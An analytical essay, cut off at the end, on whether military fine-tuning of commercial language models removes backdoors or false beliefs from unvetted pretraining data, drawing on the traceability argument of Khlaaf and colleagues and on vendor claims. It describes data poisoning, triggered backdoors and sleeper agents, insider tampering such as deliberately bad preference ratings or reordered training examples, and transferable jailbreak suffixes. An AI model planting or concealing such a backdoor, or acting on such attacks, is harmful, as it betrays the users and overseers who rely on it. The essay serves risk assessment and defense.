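# Can Defense Fine-Tuning Make Up for Unvetted Pretraining in Language Models?

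## How a commercial language model becomes a military one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Armed forces rarely train a model from scratch. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, call the cost prohibitive. Their employer, the US Army's Research and Analysis Center, instead took models that companies had already trained and released, and trained them further on Army text. Further training on a smaller, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning, and the result here is a defense-tuned model. Scale AI's Defense Llama is another, and *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as built on Meta's Llama.

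The commercial developer chose the original model's training data, much of it from the public web, and the military developer usually cannot see it. The military developer chooses only the fine-tuning data. This matters less if fine-tuning undoes much of the original training.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model starts with random weights. The training program gives it text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, so it is near zero when that probability was high and large when it was low. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to the next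 batch. Through this process the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports using 15.6 trillion tokens to pretrain the team's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

Meta filtered its corpus to remove near-duplicate pages, lines that recurred too often, and sites with a lot of personal information or adult content. It then used classifiers to score the remaining pages for quality. These steps are good at catching junk, but a fluent, original page with a false claim in it could pass all of them.

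A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is trained on requests paired with good responses. It learns to predict each response token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. Human annotators wrote some of Llama 3's SFT examples, but models generated most of them.

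The model then learns from preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Meta chose for Llama 3, makes this adjustment without the second model. For each pair, DPO minimizes −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]), where Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since the stage began, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Meta set to 0.1. This loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

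The newest common stage uses tasks that a computer can check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. The model attempts a task such as a math problem, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward only if it is correct. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. In practice, a model can go through many stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists seven for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and three of them come before post-training.

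These stages change quite different shares of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. These figures do not measure how much behavior was kept or lost. Tiny changes to nearly every weight can leave a behavior intact, and the sparse changes from reinforcement learning were spread over almost every layer, so they could in principle disturb any behavior.

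Defense developers run their own version of this sequence on top of the company's. For the third generation of the Army's model, TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell started from Mistral 7B, a small French model. They turned over 4,300 unclassified Army publications into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs and mixed in about 300,000 general ones. In *SALUTE* (2026), Park, In and colleagues started from the Chinese model Qwen3-8B-Base. They continued next-token training on about 107 million tokens of US doctrine and government documents, then used supervised fine-tuning on 255,000 defense examples, and then DPO with 19,000 defense preference pairs.

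Commercial language models wrote the question-and-answer pairs for TRACLM, and a Qwen model wrote the rejected responses in SALUTE's preference data. Both projects also mixed in general-purpose examples from public collections, and in the first round of SALUTE's supervised fine-tuning these outnumbered the defense examples by more than three to one. So even the training data that the military developer controls derives partly from text that nobody in the military has read in full. The discussion below mostly assumes that the fine-tuning set is clean, which favors the developer.

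### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but a developer can instead train only a small add-on. The standard add-on is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + γBA, where γ is a scaling constant. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

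An adapter leaves the original weights intact, so removing it restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in place, the model may behave differently from the original on any given input, because its behavior depends on the sum of the original weights and the adapter. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA forgets less of what the base model knew than full fine-tuning does, though not always. They also found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning does not produce. According to *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), intervening on the strength of these directions restores pretraining behavior. Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be closer to masking, at least with adapters, and an unwanted behavior that fine-tuning seems to have deleted may still be in the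 model.

Defense developers also use full fine-tuning. Park and colleagues updated all parameters, and so did Ruiz and Sell, whose hardware could handle models of three to seven billion parameters. Ruiz and Sell propose using adapters to fine-tune models ten times larger.

### How large is the fine-tuning set?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 3 on 100 million tokens of doctrine and 800,000 question-and-answer pairs of 250 tokens each. These assumed figures are loosely modeled on TRACLM and SALUTE and don't describe any particular vendor's dataset. The pairs total 200 million tokens, which brings the full dataset to 300 million. Meta's pretraining corpus of 15.6 trillion tokens is 52,000 times as large. Five passes through the dataset would raise the amount of fine-tuning text processed to 1.5 billion tokens, and the pretraining corpus would still be about 10,000 times as large.

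A small fine-tuning dataset can change a model's behavior a great deal. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines the hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. The paper measures how long a program must be, counting any data or weights it carries, to bring a given model up to a given score on a task. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. The paper also cites earlier work in which 1,000 examples turned a pretrained model into a good follower of instructions. By that standard, 300 million tokens is plenty. However, these results measure how little is needed to bring out an ability, and they may not apply to removing one.

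The number of training steps and the size of each step both matter, and token counts show neither. Developers control step size through the learning rate. Meta's rate peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁵ in pretraining and was scheduled to fall to a hundredth of that over 1.2 million steps. Supervised fine-tuning then ran at 10⁻⁵ for about 9,000 steps. Fine-tuning therefore took less than 1% as many steps, but at more than ten times the final scheduled pretraining rate.

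Military developers have a reason to keep the fine-tuning steps small, because they want to preserve the base model's general abilities. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (anyone can download and modify its parameters), on 1.6 million military records. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or lower worked best. In 17 of 18 comparisons on general benchmarks, the tuned model was not significantly worse than the original. This suggests that the recipe leaves most of the base model's behavior unchanged, and nothing in the recipe separates the behavior a developer wants to keep from the behavior it would rather remove.

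Fine-tuning corrects errors that the model makes on the training examples. If a model misbehaves only in situations that the fine-tuning set doesn't contain, training has no errors of that kind to correct. The behavior may still fade as a side effect, because the same weights serve many purposes and training on other examples can disrupt it.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) provides the best direct measurement of what happens to the traces that individual documents leave in a model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, using the original 50 billion tokens in the original order, but swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. They held out a closely matched partner for each inserted document, with a coin flip deciding which of the two went in. For comparison, they used the model that the developer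 had already released from the same run without the insertions.

One exposure to a new document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner. Much of this effect faded as training continued. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end, while those inserted late kept up to 82%. Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the full official post-training, with SFT, DPO and RLVR. The average effect fell to 70% of its earlier value after SFT, recovered to 90% after DPO and was 89% after RLVR.

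Billions of tokens of further pretraining eroded the traces badly. A much shorter post-training run barely changed the average trace, though it considerably changed which documents carried one. The volume of later training seems to matter, but so did timing and the learning rate, which was higher for the early documents and made their initial traces larger. The experiment is limited as evidence about planted behavior because the documents were harmless, the model was small, and a slightly raised probability is far from an action.

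### What a fine-tuned model may inherit

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose someone plants text on the web, and a cooking assistant trained on that text answers in rhyme whenever a question mentions a lighthouse but otherwise behaves normally. The rhyming is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case the mention of a lighthouse.

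To measure the backdoor, a tester who knows the trigger asks 200 cooking questions that mention a lighthouse and gets 150 rhyming answers, an attack success rate of 75%. The tester should also ask the same questions without the lighthouse, and put both sets to an unpoisoned model, to see how often rhymes occur for other reasons. If the developer then fine-tunes the assistant on ordinary recipes and the rate drops to 60%, the backdoor has persisted in weakened form. Researchers define persistence differently. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with unpoisoned models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers other than single words that researchers have tried, including long templates,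 themes and cues in another language.

A defense-tuned model might also inherit a false or slanted belief, which, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a model that always recommends one make of printer over another, or that states that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Anyone who asks about the topic gets the slanted answer, so the fault is easier to find than a backdoor, provided that someone thinks to ask and knows the right answer. The fault can arise without an adversary, because the web is full of honest mistakes. Fine-tuning has a more obvious way to help here than with backdoors, because doctrine can contradict the error directly, but only on topics that the doctrine covers.

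The pretraining corpus also contains data of unknown origin. Most web pages of unknown authorship are presumably harmless, so this gap in the records may have no effect on a model's behavior. But every model built on the corpus inherits the gap, and fine-tuning cannot close it, because further training does not reveal who wrote a page or who altered it before the company collected it. Engineers who require traceability, a documented history for every component, would consider the gap a defect even if every page were harmless.

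This is why "unvetted" and "poisoned" need to be kept distinct. A corpus is unvetted if nobody has adequately checked it, and poisoned if somebody has planted something in it. An unvetted corpus can be clean, and vetting can miss poison. Zhang and colleagues note that pretraining datasets are to some degree unverifiable because they are so large. Nearly all of them can therefore fairly be called unvetted, but we can't infer from this how many are poisoned. Similarly, finding no poison in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is weak evidence that it is clean unless the search was able to detect poison.

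The evidence therefore has to show whether fine-tuning on a small, clean military dataset would remove any harmful behavior that an unchecked corpus might have planted in a commercial model, or at least weaken it until it no longer mattered. It also has to show whether the developer could tell if the fine-tuning had worked.

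## The safety engineers' argument from traceability

Safety engineers work out whether aircraft, reactors and weapons are safe enough to use. Some of them argue that a commercial language model cannot pass the checks such systems normally face, and that military fine-tuning does not change this. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the argument. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. Sarah Myers West is also at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker is at Signal, the messaging service. Most of their paper is about a different danger, that personal data inside commercial models could help armies find and track people. The traceability argument fills one short section, and its steps are roughly these:

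1. Military systems require traceability.
2. The makers of commercial models cannot trace all of their training data or the human labor behind it.
3. Adversaries can exploit the gap.
4. Fine-tuning a commercial model for military use does not close it.
5. So armed forces may need models that are separate from commercial ones.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also describe how much evidence safety-critical systems normally need, and argue that AI companies' own evaluations do not provide it. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others. The claim about fine-tuning matters most for defense-tuned models but has the weakest support in the 2024 paper.

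### What traceability asks for

Khlaaf and colleagues define traceability as tracking and documenting "all artifacts throughout development and manufacturing processes". An artifact here is anything engineers make or use along the way, such as a drawing, a batch of steel, a file of code or a test result. If a bolt cracks in an aircraft wing, investigators with good records can trace it to its batch of steel, and then find every other aircraft with bolts from that batch. For a language model, the equivalent records would let investigators trace a bad answer back to the version of the weights, the training run, the datasets, and the people who wrote or labeled the data.

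This is a fair description of safety engineering, but it is less accurate about what the Pentagon now requires of AI. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". But the principle calls only for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, including auditable data sources, and an official could decide that a vendor's summary meets that standard. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tells developers to document the source and attributes of training data before they develop or fine-tune a model, but a developer could read that as covering only the fine-tuning set.

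*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's software acquisition policy and rated its coverage of AI traceability and provenance as partial. The policy mandates continuous cybersecurity work but has no AI-specific requirements for dataset integrity or for vetting another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt). A defense-tuned model could therefore comply with the policy and still fail the test Khlaaf and colleagues have in mind. They recommend a traceability mandate for all military AI, which suggests that they also think existing rules don't ensure traceability.

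They also overstate what traceability can do when they write that systems need it "to guarantee that no aspect of the development pipeline is compromised". Records cannot guarantee that, because a page with a named author and a perfect chain of custody may still contain a deliberate falsehood, and an employee with valid credentials can tamper with a file. Good records are still worth having because they make tampering harder to hide and easier to undo.

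### Where the record breaks off

The company knows some of the missing history but hides it from its customers, such as which sites it collected, which contractors supplied its annotators, and who could reach the training systems. A contract could require the company to disclose this. Other parts, such as who wrote an anonymous web page, may be unknown to everyone in the supply chain. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia on openness in AI, adopts the traceability argument and concludes that traceability is closely aligned with openness. Openness would help with the information companies hide, but much less with history they never knew.

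Khlaaf and colleagues give labor as much weight as data. They point out that debates about human control of weapons usually concern the person who oversees a decision and leave out the people who create and curate the training data. In RLHF, an annotator could give bad ratings on purpose to degrade the model generally or to make it fail on chosen subjects. Someone inside the training pipeline could also change the order in which the model sees its examples without altering any of them. Clean pretraining data would not remove these risks, because they extend beyond pretraining. They also extend beyond commercial developers, since the Army's TRACLM learned from question-and-answer pairs that commercial models had written.

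The paper supports its claim that adversaries can exploit the gap by citing research on poisoning web-scale datasets and an example of a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor. Such work can show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out against a model that an armed force relies on. A long record without failures is less reassuring here than in ordinary reliability work, because an adversary with a working backdoor has good reason not to use it until it is needed. A safety engineer would add that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to field the system, so nobody has to prove that the corpus is poisoned before asking the developer for evidence that it isn't. This is reasonable, but it does not establish how large the risk is, which a buyer also needs to know to weigh the risk against the model's usefulness.

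### Two meanings of "remedy"

Khlaaf and colleagues (2024) support their claim about fine-tuning mainly by citing the transferable attacks in Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). In these attacks, a user adds specially constructed text to a request, which overrides the model's safety training. Text built against one model can also work on others. Khlaaf and colleagues say that research has shown such attacks to be "always possible" across all existing foundation models, and infer that any fine-tuning or guardrails added for military purposes "could be bypassed".

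This evidence concerns a different threat, in which the attacker must control the model's input during use but doesn't need to have touched the training data. Such an attack could succeed against a model pretrained entirely on vetted text, and resistance to every such attack wouldn't rule out a backdoor. Fine-tuning might therefore protect poorly against hostile inputs yet remove planted behavior quite well, or the reverse. Only experiments on planted behavior can settle whether it persists. The traces that Banaei and colleagues followed through post-training came from harmless documents, so they are only suggestive.

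A better defense of the claim depends on what "remedy" means. Remedying a fault can mean removing it or supplying evidence that there is no fault. Fine-tuning might remove a fault, but it cannot, on its own, supply evidence that there is none.

If fine-tuning on ordinary recipes completely erased the cooking assistant's lighthouse backdoor, the developer, who never knew that lighthouses mattered, could not show that it had removed anything or that there had been anything to remove. Its records of the pretraining corpus would be unchanged. Conversely, a company might open its files and show that no text about lighthouses ever entered the corpus. This would be good evidence about the model, even though its weights had not changed.

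If the claim is about records, it is true almost by definition, because fine-tuning creates no record of earlier data. No experiment on whether faults persist could refute it. But the claim supports only the conclusion that the model fails a traceability requirement. To conclude that the model is dangerous, we also need to know whether faults from pretraining survive fine-tuning.

(The two meanings are not fully independent. If experiments showed that a certain recipe of fine-tuning reliably erased every kind of backdoor anyone could devise, then having followed the recipe would itself count as evidence that the model was sound, and the missing records would matter much less. That is a high bar, since the experimenters would have to cover attacks they hadn't thought of.)

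### How much evidence would be enough?

Khlaaf and West approach this through risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, close to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought engineers could estimate a risk but, in a democracy, should not also decide how much of it the public will bear. Khlaaf and West say AI companies are now doing both.

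They tabulate safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of thresholds in use. Each SIL limits how often a protective function, such as an automatic shutdown, may fail when needed. The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of that limit. A shutdown that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed makes the accident it guards against 1,000 times rarer.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Flawless tests needed |
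|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

The first three columns follow Khlaaf and West. The last column is a calculation of how many tests in a row a function must pass before a tester can be 95% confident that it meets the level. If the function fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is the highest value the level allows, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

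A language model can answer about 30,000 test questions in a day, so running that many tests is feasible. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the model will get in use, and a backdoor breaks that assumption. The cooking assistant could pass 30,000 tests, or 30 million, if none of them mentioned a lighthouse, and an adversary who knows the trigger could then make it fail every time. I think this is the best reason to care about a model's history, because a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how often the model will fail when an adversary chooses the inputs.

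Khlaaf and West assign no level to any military language model, and it isn't obvious how to do so without first defining a demand and a failure for a particular use. Their argument also suggests less flexibility than their table allows, since under its caption the required reduction in risk can come from "system-level or operational mitigations". Suppose a model recommends aircraft repairs, and 1 in 50 of its recommendations is dangerous. A separate automatic check that misses 1 in 200 of the dangerous ones has a failure probability of 0.5%, which is within the range for SIL 2. With that check, only 1 in 10,000 recommendations would be dangerous and get through. This calculation doesn't require the model's training history, but it assumes that the check catches errors chosen by an adversary at least as reliably as ordinary ones, and a planted error might be designed to get past that check.

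### Is full traceability the wrong demand?

The most serious objection is that full traceability is the wrong thing to ask of a system that learns. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests of that code. This is informative because changing the code changes the function. A web page has no such link to a model's behavior. Each page slightly shifts a vast number of weights, each of which reflects a vast number of pages, so even a complete list of authors would not tell anyone how the model will act. There is also too much text for anyone to read. Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens are roughly 11.7 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without a break about 89,000 years. On this view, it is better to judge the model by its behavior and the safeguards around it, much as an army judges a recruit without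 a record of everything the recruit has read.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI systems should not be judged against human performance, because they fail in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. Models also differ from people in that every copy of a model has the same weights. One trigger would therefore work on all the copies, whereas corrupting one recruit does not corrupt the others.

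*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) takes an approach closer to the objector's. It proposes turning the principles behind existing defense and intelligence frameworks into a suite of evaluations, and giving more control over strategic decisions and critical infrastructure only to sufficiently reliable models. Khlaaf and West are skeptical of general evaluations. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against its airworthiness requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, they say, a good score on generic tasks shows little about fitness for finding targets. But they are objecting to tests that have no connection to a use. They want the military to keep its established testing, which includes trials under realistic conditions, so they don't think records alone are enough.

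The objection seems to me right about authorship, since a developer cannot document who wrote 15 trillion tokens and would learn little about the model if it could. But it seems wrong about custody, because a developer can record which files went into which training run, in what order, who had access to them and whether anyone changed them after collection. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* explains that a program without such records may be unable to investigate failures, carry out forensic analysis, or return with confidence to an earlier configuration that it knows to be good. Custody records would also help expose some of the insider attacks that worry Khlaaf and colleagues, such as reordered training examples, but not falsehoods that were already in the text when the company collected it.

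### The case for separate models

Even if all the premises held, they would not show that separate military models are the solution. A military laboratory that trained its own model on text scraped from the same web would have the same gap in its knowledge of where that text came from. Separate models help with traceability only if the military can gather enough text whose origin it knows.

Khlaaf and colleagues write that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models, and they ask policymakers to assess whether armed forces can build models without commercial sources and whether the results would be more accurate. The summary on the AI Now Institute's website, *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024), is more definite and says that separate systems "will be necessary".

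The paper also concedes that military-exclusive models would share two faults with commercial ones. They would still be inaccurate, because the inaccuracy comes from deep neural networks themselves and not from who trains them. Attackers could also still extract data from them by observing their outputs. Outsiders would find it hard to query a model on a classified network, though the data they could extract would be more sensitive. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, raises the related worry that adversaries can harvest the public models underneath military ones without breaching any Pentagon system. That risk would be smaller if the military model were not built on a public one.

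Both AI Now papers also quote a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended" for operational use. Federal News Network quotes more of Rathbun's September 2023 memo, which says they are not recommended "until security control requirements have been fully investigated, identified and approved". Stars and Stripes (2025) reports the same condition. The memo therefore advised waiting for approval, which is a weaker warning than the shortened quotation suggests. It is also poor support for a claim about pretraining data, because the risk it stressed was that these services save every prompt and so might expose sensitive information.

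The memo's current standing is unclear. The Marine Corps guidance of December 2024 lists it as "superseded", a Navy spokesman called it "standing guidance" a month later, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) still cites it as a reference. Practice has changed regardless. According to ExecutiveGov, the Marine Corps has made GenAI.mil its enterprise AI platform, which includes commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

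### Khlaaf on the Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Commenting on the contracts in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than models built for military purposes. This goes further than the 2024 paper, which treated the question as something for policymakers to assess, and the article cites no measurement comparing the two kinds of model. Khlaaf also warned that sleeper agents might respond only in specific situations, and that outsiders might extract military data used for fine-tuning. The article gives one incident, in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler. Khlaaf attributed it to a change in the model's standing instructions, so it shows how much control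 a vendor has over a model in service rather than the effects of poisoned pretraining.

In that article, Khlaaf mainly demanded independent assessment. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had a related concern about the training data. "What if the data [that trained the model] was corrupted?" he asked, wondering whether China might have had access to it. He wanted companies to share their internal tests and the government to run its own, and said the government could do much more with the raw weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does rigorous safety testing and does not share its weights. With a closed model like this, the military may be unable to inspect even the finished model, let alone its training data.

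Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon’s supply chain, a top official says* reports that a senior Pentagon official has since objected that Anthropic's models contain policy preferences that could lead to ineffective equipment for troops. The objection is to values that the vendor put in deliberately, but it rests on the same assumption that what a company trains into a model carries through to military products.

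In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) added detail about the 2025 contracts, drawing on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. An excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website describes contract terms under which the companies were to forecast the risks of their own future products. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and again asked for independent assessment. It is sensible to ask the companies, because they know things about their models that no outsider knows, but treating their answers as sufficient evidence is harder to defend.

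A bill before the US Senate would require more from companies with Pentagon AI deals of at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report who has access to model weights and training, any sabotage of their data or models, and any national security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would give the military some of the custody records it now lacks, but none of the items Vincent lists concerns the origin of the web pages in a training corpus.

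## What vendors claim for defense-tuned models, and what is known of them

Companies that sell defense-tuned models say very little about the data used to pretrain them. They mostly claim that their models know military subjects, write in the right style, answer questions that commercial models refuse, and run on networks the government controls, all of which could be true of a model with a backdoor.

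### Scale AI's claims for Defense Llama

In November 2024, Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI software to the military, announced a version of Meta's Llama 3 for planning operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses. Scale said in the announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), that it had trained the model on a "vast dataset" that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The model follows the house style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and officials can use it only through Donovan, Scale's platform for government users. According to Scale, the training lets the model give "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses". The company did not disclose the size of the dataset or any test scores.

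Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* that Scale used supervised fine-tuning on the military and legal material and used human feedback for the tone. He said the team built many examples of preferred responses from the intelligence community's existing style guides.

Tadross said the team also wanted fewer refusals. Developers train commercial models on internet text and then tune them for the public, with protections that stop the models from discussing warfare. Those protections stayed in place on classified networks, where a model might advise an officer planning an exercise to seek a diplomatic solution. Tadross mentioned the internet data to explain the refusals and did not discuss what else the models might have learned from it.

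In the demonstration, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and another commercial model. One question asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian facility, and another asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model declined both. Defense Llama answered at length, and Tadross judged its answer about Iran consistent with what Iran had done. The demonstration shows that Defense Llama was more willing to answer, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the vendor chose the questions and vouched for the answers.

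No one claims in the announcement, the interview or Scale AI's product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, that Llama 3's pretraining data was vetted, so it would be unfair to accuse Scale of a false claim about pretraining. Meta did filter the data, but its filters could not establish who wrote a page or why. On the product page, Scale says it tests its custom models for performance, reliability and safety on its own benchmarks, but again gives no scores. A buyer could still easily take a phrase like "safely and securely" to cover more than Scale has shown.

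It is hard to tell how much anyone uses Defense Llama today. Its base model, Llama 3, is now more than two years old. In 2024 Tadross said that some combatant commands already had access, but would not identify the units or the networks. On an undated page of its website, Scale AI offers customers "pre-existing models like Defense Llama". Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports a Pentagon contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of one the company received the previous September. The deal shows that Scale's defense business is growing, but not whether Defense Llama is in use.

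### The airstrike example

Scale's website illustrated Defense Llama with a hypothetical user asking which guided bombs an F-35B could drop to bring down a reinforced concrete building while minimizing harm to its surroundings. The answer shown suggested three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Munitions experts told The Intercept that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found factual errors, including a type of 500-pound bomb that is not in the US arsenal. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the model "completely fails" at the task.

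The experts also objected that the question gives only the building's material and assumes a type of weapon before anyone has studied the target. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, warned that a user without munitions expertise would be less likely to question the errors.

Scale replied that the image was never meant to represent the product's real output. Its spokesperson, Heather Horniak, said the example was meant only to show that a model customized for defense can respond to military questions, and called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the deployed model's output. The company then added the caption "for demo purposes only".

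If Horniak is right, the example is not evidence for or against the deployed model, and neither the announcement nor the product page gives any results instead. An outsider also can't tell whether the errors in the example came from Llama 3's pretraining, Scale's fine-tuning, or whoever made the image. The complaint about the question is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on where the answer came from. A good human adviser would have challenged the question's premise, and a developer who trains a model to stop refusing may also be training it not to raise such challenges.

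### Models with published results

EdgeRunner AI, a startup whose models run on laptops and other local hardware, has disclosed much more. Its EdgeRunner 20B, described earlier, is a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A 2025 paper by FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, on four military test sets at three levels of reasoning effort. It did significantly better than GPT-5 in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The company counted the other seven as ties.

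These results only loosely support the paper's title, which claims "parity" with GPT-5. A tie here means that the test did not detect a difference, and small tests often miss real ones. EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on the combat-medic questions at medium effort, which counted as a tie. A 39% gap on the cyber operations set, which had only 142 questions, also counted as a tie. The largest set, with 5,000 questions on general military knowledge, is more informative. EdgeRunner 20B made 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 on that set at medium effort.

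Language models also helped produce three of the four test sets, through an adapted version of the pipeline that generated the training data. These tests may favor a model trained on that data. EdgeRunner keeps the tests private and publishes only relative error rates, though it invites US service members and civil servants to request an audit.

The SALUTE project has more complete figures. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defense company, paid for nearly all of the work. Park and colleagues raised their base model's score on their multiple-choice defense questions from 72% to 86%. Continued pretraining on doctrine alone brought it to 79%, and the later stages added the rest. GPT-5 scored 92%. Here too, one pipeline generated both the training and test questions, although the team kept the test's source passages out of training. The team released SALUTE for research only, not for real operations.

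In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model they fine-tuned on Army data. According to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the model cut error rates on six new Army benchmarks by up to 37%, a figure that reflects only the best of the six results.

| Model | Base model | Defense training data | Published result |
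|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Doctrine, law and policy; size undisclosed | No scores in Scale's announcement or product page |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 million records | 3 wins, 7 ties and 2 losses against GPT-5 |
| SALUTE | Qwen3-8B-Base | 107 million tokens, 255,000 question-and-answer pairs, 19,000 preference pairs | 86% on its own test, up from 72% |
| EdgeRunner-Camo | Not named in the announcement | Army data, some of it from the Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT | Up to 37% fewer errors on six Army tests |

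Companies sometimes describe such models as if they had built them from scratch. EdgeRunner 20B began with OpenAI's weights and EdgeRunner Medium with Mistral's, but in Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use*, EdgeRunner's chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said the company was "starting from the ground up". According to the article, the company's training data contains more than 30 billion tokens on subjects such as doctrine, tactics and military history. That is a lot for a specialized model, but only about 0.2% of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

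### General models on GenAI.mil

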